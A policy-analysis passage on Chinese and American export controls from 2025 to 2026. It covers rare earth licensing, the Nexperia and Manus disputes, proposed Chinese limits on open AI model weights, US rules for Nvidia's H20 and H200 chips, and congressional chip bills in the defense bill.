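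Consolidation also began before the controls. By 2024 the government was giving mining quotas only to Northern Rare Earth and China Rare Earth Group. Licensing may have further favored large companies. In December 2025 MOFCOM issued its first general licenses, which cover repeated shipments to one customer, and three of the country's largest magnet makers received them. Smaller competitors still had to apply for each sale.

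The October 2025 rules were the first in which MOFCOM required foreign companies to get Chinese licenses for sales between two other countries, according to White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*. A foreign product needed a license if Chinese rare earth items made up at least 0.1 percent of its value. A chipmaking machine worth €60 million would have reached that threshold with €60,000 worth of Chinese magnets. The American threshold for sales to China is usually 25 percent. MOFCOM would review sales case by case if the buyer was making advanced chips or AI with possible military uses, according to Jones Day's *China imposes extraterritorial export control measures over rare earth items* (2025).

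China now also claimed authority over ASML's products. The company lobbied Dutch and American allies for alternatives, according to an anonymous source quoted in Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths*. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea, MOFCOM suspended the October measures until November 10, 2026, so no exporter had to apply under the 0.1 percent rule, which had been due to start in December. The law firm Pillsbury noted that the legal framework remained in place. MOFCOM's *商务部公告2025年第72号* (2025) separately suspended the part of the 2024 mineral ban that covered the United States until November 27, 2026. Neither decision ended the licensing that began in April 2025, which had cost magnet makers sales.

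MOFCOM has kept expanding its export controls. In January 2026 it banned dual-use exports to Japanese military users during a dispute over Taiwan. The ban made Toyota's reported fear of losing Chinese minerals look reasonable. In June it expanded its procedure for reporting people who break the mineral rules, according to CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control*.

Drone makers have more to lose than the mineral producers because they sell so much of their output abroad. In 2022, China exported 1,004,894 drones of the types that MOFCOM later controlled, including 420,021 to the United States, according to *China's new export control regulations* by Geopolitechs. How far drone makers objected in private is unknown.

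### Nexperia

Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars and appliances. Wingtech, a Chinese company on the American blacklist, owns it. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government gave itself the power to block Nexperia's major decisions, saying it feared the company's Chinese chief executive would move technology and production out of Europe. A Dutch court soon suspended him. On October 4, MOFCOM banned Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting certain finished chips.

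The ban had a large effect because Nexperia made most of its chips in Europe but sent about 70 percent of them to China for packaging. Carmakers began to run short of chips within weeks, and Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico. MOFCOM started granting exemptions for civilian buyers in November, and on November 19 the Dutch minister suspended his order.

Wingtech wanted control of Nexperia back, and the ban put pressure on the Dutch government to give way. China's semiconductor industry association publicly supported the company only after MOFCOM had acted. It is not known whether Wingtech asked for the ban. Wingtech did not get everything it wanted, because in February 2026 the Dutch court ordered a full investigation and left the chief executive suspended. The ban also hurt Wingtech's factory in Dongguan, which ran short of wafers when Nexperia's European side stopped sending them.

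### Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Butterfly Effect, a startup with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched it in March 2025. After the American investment firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round, the company closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and reincorporated in Singapore, which let it avoid American limits on investing in Chinese AI, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). In December 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, bought the company for more than $2 billion.

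MOFCOM announced in January that it would check whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with the rules on technology exports and foreign investment. Meta said that the deal "complied fully with applicable law", according to ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). In the spring, China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, ordered Meta to reverse the purchase on security grounds. Lee (2026) reported in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* that Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus by June. In August, Manus announced that it would become independent again and delete some users' data from its months under Meta.

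The founders regained control of Manus, but its future ownership was still unsettled in September, when China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) reported talk of the Chinese internet company Tencent becoming its largest shareholder.

Moving to Singapore had gotten Manus around American investment rules but not Chinese ones, because Beijing treated the technology and the people who built it as Chinese wherever the company was registered. Neither Manus nor Meta is known to have won any concession by lobbying. The order probably influenced other Chinese startups more than a published rule would have, since founders who want to sell to an American buyer now have to assume that Beijing may undo the deal after the buyer has paid.

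### Releasing model weights

Chinese companies compete abroad largely by publishing the weights of their AI models, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone with enough hardware can run them. In June 2026 officials led by MOFCOM began closed meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) on whether to restrict this. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. Officials also discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, and concern about American models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which is skilled at cyberattacks, had made them more cautious (The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026)).

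In a July speech, Xi called for open source and cooperation, and then for "security and controllability", which gave both sides of the debate over open releases something to cite. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argued against reading the speech as a simple endorsement of open releases.

On October 16 the two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI, in MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). They would ban exports of AI that writes and mutates malicious code, and require a license for AI that helps find software vulnerabilities. The ban would also cover core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The ministries said that most AI technology would remain free to export. MOFCOM's spokesperson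 explained how the rules would apply to a model in the restricted group:

| What the Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Puts a small version on users' own devices | Outside the controls |
| Publishes the technology as open source | License, but close to automatic |
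| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | License, possibly automatic |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | License |

If an Indonesian bank wanted to run a restricted Chinese model on its own computers in Jakarta, the developer would need a license to install it there. But if the developer first published the weights under a near-automatic license, the bank could download and run them without approval, because the draft does not cover technology that is already public. As written, the draft would therefore do little to stop foreigners from using open models. It would mainly give MOFCOM notice of each release and a chance to refuse it. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) similarly concluded that Beijing was showing it could cut off the supply.

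The draft is much milder than the strictest option from the summer, which clearly suited the companies at those meetings. The spokesperson said that officials had listened to the main companies before drafting. These facts suggest that the companies may have influenced the draft, but none of their requests are public, and Xi had already endorsed open source. Officials may also have raised the strictest option without intending to adopt it.

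The public had until November 15 to comment by email, fax or letter, and companies had to stamp their comments with an official seal. The notice does not commit the ministries to publishing the comments.

One part took effect immediately and requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies, including deals already under way, until the ministries adopt the final catalogue. Companies must also register when control of Chinese technology passes to a foreign owner, which would probably cover another case like Manus. On October 22 an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese AI developer, had registered to release models openly and license them abroad (ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026)). Both companies completed the process within six days, which suggests that registration was not yet much of an obstacle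 for well-known developers.

### Buying Nvidia chips

Many of China's AI developers would rather buy chips from Nvidia than from Chinese chipmakers, but government planners want Chinese chips to replace American ones. Officials have mostly handled this conflict through meetings and private instructions, so nearly everything known about it comes from press reports that cite unnamed sources.

The first public warning came through four industry associations, including those for carmakers and internet companies. On December 3, 2024, the day after the American memory rule, they told members that American chips were no longer safe or reliable. In July 2025, after Washington let Nvidia resume selling the H20, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security flaws in the chip. Nvidia denied building in any back door. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying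 the H20. The Financial Times reported that they were partly reacting to a remark by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Chinese developers should get "addicted" to American technology.

In September the regulator told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to the same newspaper. Some had planned to buy tens of thousands. Officials had first asked Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu how their own chips compared with Nvidia's, and concluded that the Chinese ones were good enough. This was much like a foreign availability test run by the importing country. As with the American computer makers' claims in the 1990s, the evidence came from companies that stood to gain from the answer, though Alibaba and Baidu had mixed interests because they design chips and also buy Nvidia's.

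Cambricon's revenue in the first half of 2025 was more than 40 times that of a year earlier, and it made a profit of about a billion yuan. American controls had already pushed buyers toward Chinese chips by then, so the purchasing restrictions can explain only part of its later growth.

DeepSeek's experience supports the developers' side. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged it to train its next model on Huawei chips. The training runs kept failing, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips to train the model and used Huawei's to run it.

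Chinese officials were strictest with state-funded projects. In November 2025 Reuters reported that they had ordered new data centers with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, and to remove foreign ones if construction was less than 30 percent complete. Private companies had more freedom to buy foreign chips. After Washington agreed to allow sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200, Chinese companies ordered more than two million for 2026, according to Reuters. Chinese customs officers at first turned the chips away, but in late January 2026 Beijing approved more than 400,000 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Officials had also discussed requiring buyers to purchase a set proportion of Chinese chips with each order.

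## Nvidia, its customers and Washington, January 2025 to February 2026

Between January 2025 and February 2026, American officials restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, allowed them again, asked for a share of the revenue and then approved a much faster chip. During the same period, Chinese officials were deciding how many American chips their companies could buy. Nvidia openly fought the American restrictions, and some of its largest customers lobbied against the company.

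### The diffusion rule

In its last week in office, the Biden administration extended chip controls to nearly the whole world. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an interim final rule of January 15, 2025, required a license to export powerful data center chips to any country. Officials wanted to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through third countries and to keep the largest data centers in the United States and allied countries. The rule sorted countries into three groups. The table draws on the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, and on Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

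| Group | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 close allies | Britain, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan | License exception for companies based there |
| Most other countries | India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates | Licenses likely up to a national cap, then refused |
| Countries under an American arms embargo, and Macau | China, Russia | Presumption of denial |

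The cap for each country in the middle group was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the cap equaled about 50,000 H100s. A government that gave Washington security assurances could get up to twice as many. A single buyer could also import about 1,700 H100s a year without a license.

Large cloud companies could apply for a standing approval that exempted them from the national caps but let them place no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country. A company with a million H100s could install at most 70,000 in India. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) noted that the H20 did not count against the caps because it was below the control threshold. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models.

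### Opposition and withdrawal

Oracle, which rents out computing power, attacked the rule before BIS published it. Its *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (Glueck, 2025) objected that the draft gave the industry only 60 days to prepare. The published rule gave 120, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. This is modest evidence of influence, since Oracle's complaint was public, specific and made ten days before publication, though other companies may have made it too. The extra time mattered because it moved the compliance date from mid-March to May 15, and companies used those months to lobby a new administration.

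Glueck also wrote that the rule would shrink the global market for American chip companies by 80 percent and hand it to China. This foreign availability argument was weak, because even the 200,000 advanced AI chips that BIS gave as Huawei's limit for 2025 would have equaled the combined caps of only four middle-group countries.

Nvidia had usually left public criticism to trade associations. As late as December 2024 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, described his dealings with the Biden administration as "great", according to Goldman (2025), in *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips*. In January 2025, a week before the second Trump administration began, Nvidia called Biden's new export control rule a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret" and praised the first Trump administration. It also said the rule would control technology found in ordinary gaming computers.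 That was misleading, because a license exception let companies ship chips not meant for data centers to every country outside the embargoed group. The Semiconductor Industry Association and SEMI also wrote to President Biden opposing the rule, according to Virtualization Review (2025).

Microsoft, which was spending $700 million to expand its data centers in Poland, had a different complaint. *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* (Microsoft, 2025) described Polish leaders asking why Washington had put their country in the second tier. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that China was telling second-tier countries they could not rely on the United States, according to Semafor (2025).

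AI developers were less hostile to the rule. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, urged the White House in March to keep the three groups but admit more countries to the top one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supported the rule but asked BIS in April to lower the 1,700-chip allowance, because smugglers could set up many small buyers that each stayed under the limit. The Carnegie Endowment made the same criticism and suggested an allowance of about 300. Anthropic also cited cases of smugglers hiding chips in a fake pregnancy belly and packing them with live lobsters, which Nvidia dismissed as "tall tales".

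Each company's position fits its business. Nvidia earns money on every chip it exports, while Anthropic mostly sells hosted access to its models and competes with Chinese developers who need those chips. These interests do not make either argument wrong. Smuggling was enough of a problem that officials had already extended controls to dozens of countries in 2023 to curb it.

BIS withdrew the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". The first two arguments came from Nvidia and Oracle and the third from Microsoft, but the administration had its own reasons to use them. Trump was in Saudi Arabia on the day of the withdrawal,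 and within weeks Nvidia announced large projects there and in the United Arab Emirates. He wanted to trade chips for investment country by country, which a fixed cap would have made harder.

The diffusion rule's text stayed in the regulations, though BIS told its staff not to enforce it. When the agency eased the rules for China in January 2026, it amended a paragraph that the diffusion rule had added.

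### The H20, April to August 2025

Nvidia had much less success at first with its sales to China. On April 9, 2025, the government told the company that it needed a license to sell the H20 there. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its connection bandwidth or a combination of the two, according to Nvidia's securities filing the next week (Nvidia, 2025). This closed the gap in the 2023 thresholds that Nvidia had used to design the chip. As in 2022, officials notified the company without publishing a rule.

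The government said that Chinese buyers might use H20s in a supercomputer. An outside group had claimed that Tencent had already installed H20s in a facility for training a large model, "very likely" in breach of existing limits on supercomputers, according to *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters story carried by Fidelity.

Huang had recently attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, and press reports said that the administration had then dropped its plan to restrict the chip. As Data Center Dynamics pointed out, the administration restricted it anyway. Huang's access to the president did not guarantee the result he wanted.

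Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in roughly the first ten weeks of the quarter, before the notice. After it, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, could not ship another $2.5 billion worth of chips that quarter, and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales in the next.

In July Huang met Trump at the White House, and within days Nvidia said the government had assured it of licenses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave another explanation, telling Reuters that the H20 was part of a trade deal with China over rare earth magnets. Fortune (2025) also described the reversal as part of the trade truce.

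Nvidia and AMD got the licenses in August after agreeing to an unusual condition, giving the government 15 percent of their revenue from the licensed sales to China. Trump said that he had asked for 20 percent and that Huang had bargained him down. This is one of the few export control cases where the official who made the decision described what the company asked for and how much he conceded. The two men bargained only over the percentage, since by then both wanted the sales to go ahead.

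The arrangement's legality was doubtful. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 Act forbids fees for processing license applications. Nvidia told investors later that month that officials expected 15 percent or more of the revenue from licensed H20 sales but had not published a regulation requiring it. In the end, Nvidia made only about $60 million from H20 sales under the August licenses, so the government's share would have been about $9 million. Chinese officials had by then told companies to avoid the chip.

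### The GAIN AI Act

That autumn Nvidia's opponents in Congress tried to take part of the decision away from the president. The GAIN AI Act would have required Nvidia, AMD and other chipmakers to offer their powerful AI chips to American customers before selling them to China or any other country under an arms embargo. Its sponsors attached it to the defense bill, which Congress passes every year, so proposals that would struggle alone can pass as part of it.

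Suppose Nvidia had 100,000 chips ready, an American cloud company wanted 80,000 and a Chinese company wanted 50,000. Under the bill, Nvidia would have had to fill the American order first and could then have sought licenses to sell at most 20,000 to the Chinese buyer. Without the bill, Nvidia could split the chips as its licenses allowed, and might favor whichever customer paid more.

This explains why Microsoft and Amazon supported the bill. Both buy enormous numbers of Nvidia chips and would have moved ahead of Chinese competitors in the queue. Anthropic also backed it. Supporters in Congress and groups worried about AI safety wanted instead to keep computing power from the Chinese military and Chinese AI companies. Microsoft's support in the autumn was less of a change than it looks, because the limits it had opposed in February applied to where it could put its own chips, not to where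 Nvidia could sell chips.

Nvidia argued that the bill would restrict competition around the world and was unnecessary because the company would never deprive American customers to serve others. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if Nvidia was always going to serve Americans first, a law requiring it would have changed few sales and mainly added paperwork. Its strong opposition suggests that it expected the bill to limit its sales at some point, or feared that officials would use the certification to delay Chinese orders.

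The White House sided with Nvidia and lobbied against the provision, according to *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a Bloomberg story carried by Transport Topics. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, had repeatedly argued that selling more chips to China would strengthen American technological leadership. Huang met members of Congress in Washington on December 3, 2025. That day Bloomberg reported that the provision was not in the defense bill, and the final law left it out.

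Lawmakers had probably decided to drop the provision from the defense bill before Huang arrived, so his visit is poor evidence of influence. The White House's opposition is a better explanation, because Republican leaders wanted the president to sign the bill and had good reason to remove a provision he disliked. Nvidia's most valuable lobbying was therefore whatever it had done earlier to win over the White House.

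Very little of that would show up in lobbying reports, which do not list the chief executive's dinners. OpenSecrets, which compiles the official disclosures, put Nvidia's lobbying spending at $90,000 in 2022 and $500,000 in 2023, according to Goldman. In early 2025, Nvidia was selling about $500,000 worth of H20s every eleven minutes. Microsoft and Amazon lost despite having long had far larger lobbying operations.

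### The H200

On December 8, five days after the GAIN AI Act failed, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and AMD its comparable MI325X, if they paid the government a 25 percent fee (JD Supra). The H200 has the same processor as the H100, which officials had kept out of China since 2022, but its memory is larger and faster.

BIS carried out the decision in its rule of January 15, 2026. The rule left the control threshold unchanged, so the chips still need a license. To qualify for case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

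| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| License threshold since 2023 | 4,800 | None |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 |
| Ceiling for case-by-case review, 2026 | 21,000 | 6,500 |

The H200's processing performance is nearly seven times the H20's and more than three times the license threshold. The ceiling is just above AMD's chip, much as the 2002 computer speed limit matched a popular server. In both cases officials seem to have chosen the products first and then the number.

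An applicant must also meet a long list of conditions, which BIS set out in the rule:

- It must show that the exports will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users.
- Its total exports of the chip to China, measured in TPP, may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States since the chip went on sale.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment inside the United States.
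- Military users may not buy the chips or use them remotely, and the buyer must screen its cloud customers.
- A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass on model weights trained on them to users it has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees.

The limit on volume could be the tightest of these. To supply the more than two million H200s that Chinese companies had ordered for 2026, Nvidia would have had to ship more than four million to American customers first. The rule counts every American sale since a chip's launch, so Nvidia can export more of an older chip that has sold widely than of a new one.

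The first condition does much of what the GAIN AI Act would have done, so Microsoft and Amazon got something close to their priority after losing in Congress. The condition is weaker than the Act because BIS can drop it at any time and relies first on the chipmaker's own certification, which BIS promises to check. BIS issued the rule as final, with no comment period, so there is no file of requests to compare with the text. The condition may have come from the cloud companies, from members of Congress or from officials who wanted to answer both.

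The testing condition helps the government collect the fee Trump had announced. Nvidia's chips come mostly from Taiwan, and the rule keeps the presumption of denial for chips shipped to China from anywhere but the United States. Each H200 must therefore enter the United States before going to China. At the same time, the administration raised tariffs on chips with the same performance limits, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). A 25 percent import tariff can bring in the fee without taxing an export. Nvidia's terms were worse than in August, when the rate was 15 percent, but the H200 was worth much more than the chip covered by that arrangement.

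Officials justified the change in terms similar to Nvidia's. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that controlled sales of the H200 "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (BIS (2026)). ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Trump on jobs, manufacturing and benefits to taxpayers. In 2022 BIS had argued that exporters could not reliably tell civilian buyers in China from military ones. The new rule requires exporters to make this distinction, and BIS did not explain why doing so had become easier.

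### What Nvidia had sold

These permissions had produced almost no sales by late February 2026. On February 24, David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). That month the government licensed Nvidia to ship small amounts to particular Chinese customers, but Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said the company had not yet earned any revenue from them (Ma, *Nvidia secures license for H200 chip sale to China*, 2026).

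Both governments had held back sales, but by February Washington was stricter than Beijing. In January Beijing had approved 400,000 or more H200s, far more than the "small amounts" that American officials had licensed.

Nvidia reported record quarterly revenue of $68.1 billion, up 73 percent from a year earlier, and assumed no data center computing revenue from China in its forecast for the next quarter. The company had lost a large market, as Kress had warned in 2023, but the loss had not yet slowed its growth. That weakens the argument that American chip companies need Chinese sales to pay for their research, at least while demand elsewhere exceeds what Nvidia can make.

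### Bargaining with Beijing

Nvidia's successes in China policy may owe less to its lobbying than to trade talks between the US and Chinese governments. The clearest evidence is the reversal of a control that had little to do with Nvidia. In May 2025 BIS told the leading suppliers of chip design software that they needed licenses to sell to China. It lifted the requirement in early July, as part of the same truce that Lutnick linked to the H20.

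The rule on subsidiaries followed the same pattern on a larger scale. A company on the Entity List could once buy American goods through an unlisted subsidiary. On September 29, 2025, BIS extended the license requirements to any company at least half owned by listed companies, counting their stakes together. If one listed company owned 30 percent of a parts maker and another owned 25 percent, sales to the parts maker now faced the same license requirements as sales to its listed owners. Exporters disliked the rule because they had to trace the owners of their customers' owners.

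China answered on October 9 with its rare earth rules, and Trump and Xi met three weeks later. Each side then suspended its measure for a year from November 10. This gave the exporters relief, but a trade between the two governments, with matching dates, explains it much better than the exporters' complaints do.

| Date | American decision | Nvidia's interest | Relations with China |
|---|---|---|---|
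| April 9, 2025 | License required for the H20 | Against | Trump raises tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 percent the same day |
| July 2025 | H20 sales to resume | In favor | June truce over magnets and chip design software |
| September 29, 2025 | Subsidiaries rule | Small | Truce in force, talks continuing |
| November 10, 2025 | Subsidiaries rule suspended | Small | Follows the Trump–Xi meeting |
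| December 8, 2025 | H200 sales allowed | In favor | Truce in force |

Trade bargaining fits the first four rows well. For the July decision, it is hard to separate from lobbying, because Huang and Beijing's negotiators both stood to gain and Trump heard from both within weeks.

Trade bargaining with China does not explain the H200 decision well. The truce was already a month old, and no Chinese concession followed that anyone has linked to the chip. Trump had earlier said he was open to selling China a weakened version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip, which members of his cabinet opposed, so the H200 decision looks more like a compromise within the administration than a term of the truce. Chinese customs officers at first turned the chips away, which they probably would not have done if their government had bargained for them. But Nvidia and Sacks had been asking for more sales to China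 all year.

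## New American chip rules and the defense bill, March to December 2026

The US government granted export licenses more freely after February. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the Trump administration approved shipments of about 879,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Nvidia and AMD may have delivered fewer, since an approval does not require a sale.

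The House Foreign Affairs Committee released these figures, which are normally confidential, on November 19. By then Congress was close to taking some chip decisions away from the administration.

### What the four bills would do

Members of Congress were pressing their colleagues to pass at least four bills, summarized in Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Each bill deals with a different way for China to get computing power.

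| Bill | What it would do | What it is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Give Congress more power over exports of advanced AI chips | Sales that a president approves and Congress thinks dangerous |
| Chip Security Act | Make companies track where advanced AI chips are | Smuggling |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department restrict the renting of chips abroad | Chinese companies using chips in other countries that they cannot import |
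| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict sales and maintenance of chipmaking equipment | Chinese factories buying from Dutch or Japanese suppliers what American ones cannot sell |

The AI OVERWATCH Act borrows from the way Congress handles arms sales. The version introduced by Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee, would give committees in both chambers 30 days to examine a planned sale and let Congress vote to block it. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the bill would also prohibit selling China and several other countries Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, or anything comparable for at least 18 months.

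Supporters of the bill can point to the administration's reversals over the H20 in 2025. But limits set by statute can become outdated because chips change faster than laws, as computer makers found with the notification rules of the 1990s. A ban that expires after 18 months would avoid some of that problem if Congress does not renew it.

The Chip Security Act depends on locating chips. One method is for a server at a known place to send the chip a signal and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometers away. If a chip sold to a data center in Singapore were in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, its reply to a Singapore server would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler could still disconnect the chip, and the seller would then know that something was wrong but not where the chip had gone.

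Tracking could also reduce sales to honest customers. A legal requirement to build tracking into chips would lend some support to Chinese regulators' accusation that the H20 has a back door, much as key recovery gave foreign competitors an argument against American encryption.

The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department the power to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they cannot import. For example, a Chinese AI company that wants to train a model on 5,000 Blackwell chips can rent them from a data center in Malaysia and send its data and instructions over the internet. Because the chips never leave Malaysia, the rental is hard to treat as an export of the chips.

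A strict ban on chip sales makes renting and smuggling more attractive, which is a good argument for passing the first three bills together. The MATCH Act, which Dutch ministers were lobbying against, matters over a longer period, because China will try harder to make its own chips if it cannot buy or rent foreign ones. It is also the only one of the four bills that gives American chip equipment makers what they had long asked for.

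### Into the defense bill

Nvidia benefited in December 2025 when congressional leaders kept the GAIN AI Act out of the annual defense bill. Supporters of tighter controls started earlier the next time, and by mid-July 2026 they had added the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act to the bill for fiscal year 2027. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

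By late September, Nvidia and AMD were asking the administration to get the chip provisions removed from the bill or softened, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). The administration was a sensible target because White House opposition had done more than anything else to defeat the GAIN AI Act. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, warned that corporate profit could override national security and pressed Trump to confirm that Huang would not be at the negotiating table.

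By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defense bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, as Cooper and Burke (2026) describe in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. Leaders of the two chambers then had to agree on a single text. These negotiations give lobbyists a good opportunity, since a few people can remove a provision without a public vote. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business association, lobbied publicly by publishing its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), addressed to the leaders of both Armed Services Committees.

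Opponents of the provisions also objected on procedural grounds. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, urged Congress in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) to pass the defense bill without the chip provisions to avoid harming the AI chip industry. His argument has some force, because members who object to one provision will rarely vote against the whole military budget. But the text that House Republicans published in December also contains a water projects act and a forestry act, and chips for Chinese AI developers are more closely related to defense than either.

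### Huang's resignation and return

In early November the press reported a past romantic relationship between Huang and a former executive of Megaspeed, a data center firm that bought Nvidia chips. American authorities suspect her of spying for the Chinese government and suspect Megaspeed of helping China obtain restricted chips. These are allegations, and Beijing has denied that she is a spy. Huang told lawmakers he did not believe she was one, according to AP's *Lawmakers accuse Nvidia CEO of 'willful blindness' to national security risks* (2026).

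Huang resigned as chief executive and as a director on November 12, and Nvidia named its finance chief, Colette Kress, as his interim replacement. On November 22 Trump wrote that he hoped the company would reinstate Huang, and the board did so unanimously the next day, after hearing from senior government officials (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Trump said that the attorney general had found no evidence of unlawful conduct and no security risk in Huang's return. He also told Nvidia to continue its internal investigation of its compliance with export controls.

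Congress kept pressing for chip limits after Huang returned. On the day he resigned, House Speaker Mike Johnson had told reporters that there was a "developing consensus" for limiting chip exports to China. On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His committee handles export controls in the Senate, and Faisal described him as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed.

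The affair probably made the chip provisions in the defense bill much harder to remove, but it did not put them there. Three of them had been in the bill since July. In 2025 a Republican leader could drop the GAIN AI Act as a favor to the White House with little political risk. After November 2026, anyone who dropped a chip provision would have had to explain why he was helping Nvidia.

Huang's testimony also weakened Nvidia's case against a law requiring it to track its chips, because he no longer denied that smuggling happens. Nvidia had dismissed smuggling stories as "tall tales", and in 2025 Huang had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". When two congressional committees questioned him on December 1, he said that he had seen reports of smuggling, did not deny it and considered it a "complex problem". He also said he was unaware that the Chinese military used Nvidia chips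 and would defer to the government on such matters. This account comes from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). The committee's Republican majority wrote it, and the committee's chair is the author of the AI OVERWATCH Act, so it presumably selects the answers that hurt Nvidia most.

### The remote access rule

On November 15, three days after Huang resigned, BIS released an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers. BIS (2026) said the rule would keep companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions, and would treat remote access more like physical shipments. The withdrawn diffusion rule of 2025 had tried to limit how many chips each country could have. A remote access control instead restricts who may use the chips, so it can work only if data center operators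 know who their customers really are.

Officials had probably drafted much of the rule before the scandal, since three days is too short to write one on such a complicated subject, but the scandal may have led them to release it sooner. Chinese AI companies expected a rule like this. Reuters reported on November 13 that they were trying to rent Nvidia computing capacity outside China because they feared that Washington would tighten the rules on remote access. Chinese chipmakers had stocked up on lithography machines in 2023 for much the same reason.

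The rule partly overlaps with the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress had not passed. A data center company could therefore argue that the Commerce Department needed a new law to restrict renting and that the rule exceeds the department's authority, one of the few grounds on which exporters can sue under the 2018 Act. Passing the bill would probably settle the matter in the government's favor.

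BIS normally writes its own rules, but it said that this one was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. At the time, senior White House officials were discussing whether to push out Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Lawmakers had criticized him over the government's oversight of Nvidia's exports and the administration's refusal to blacklist dozens of Chinese companies.

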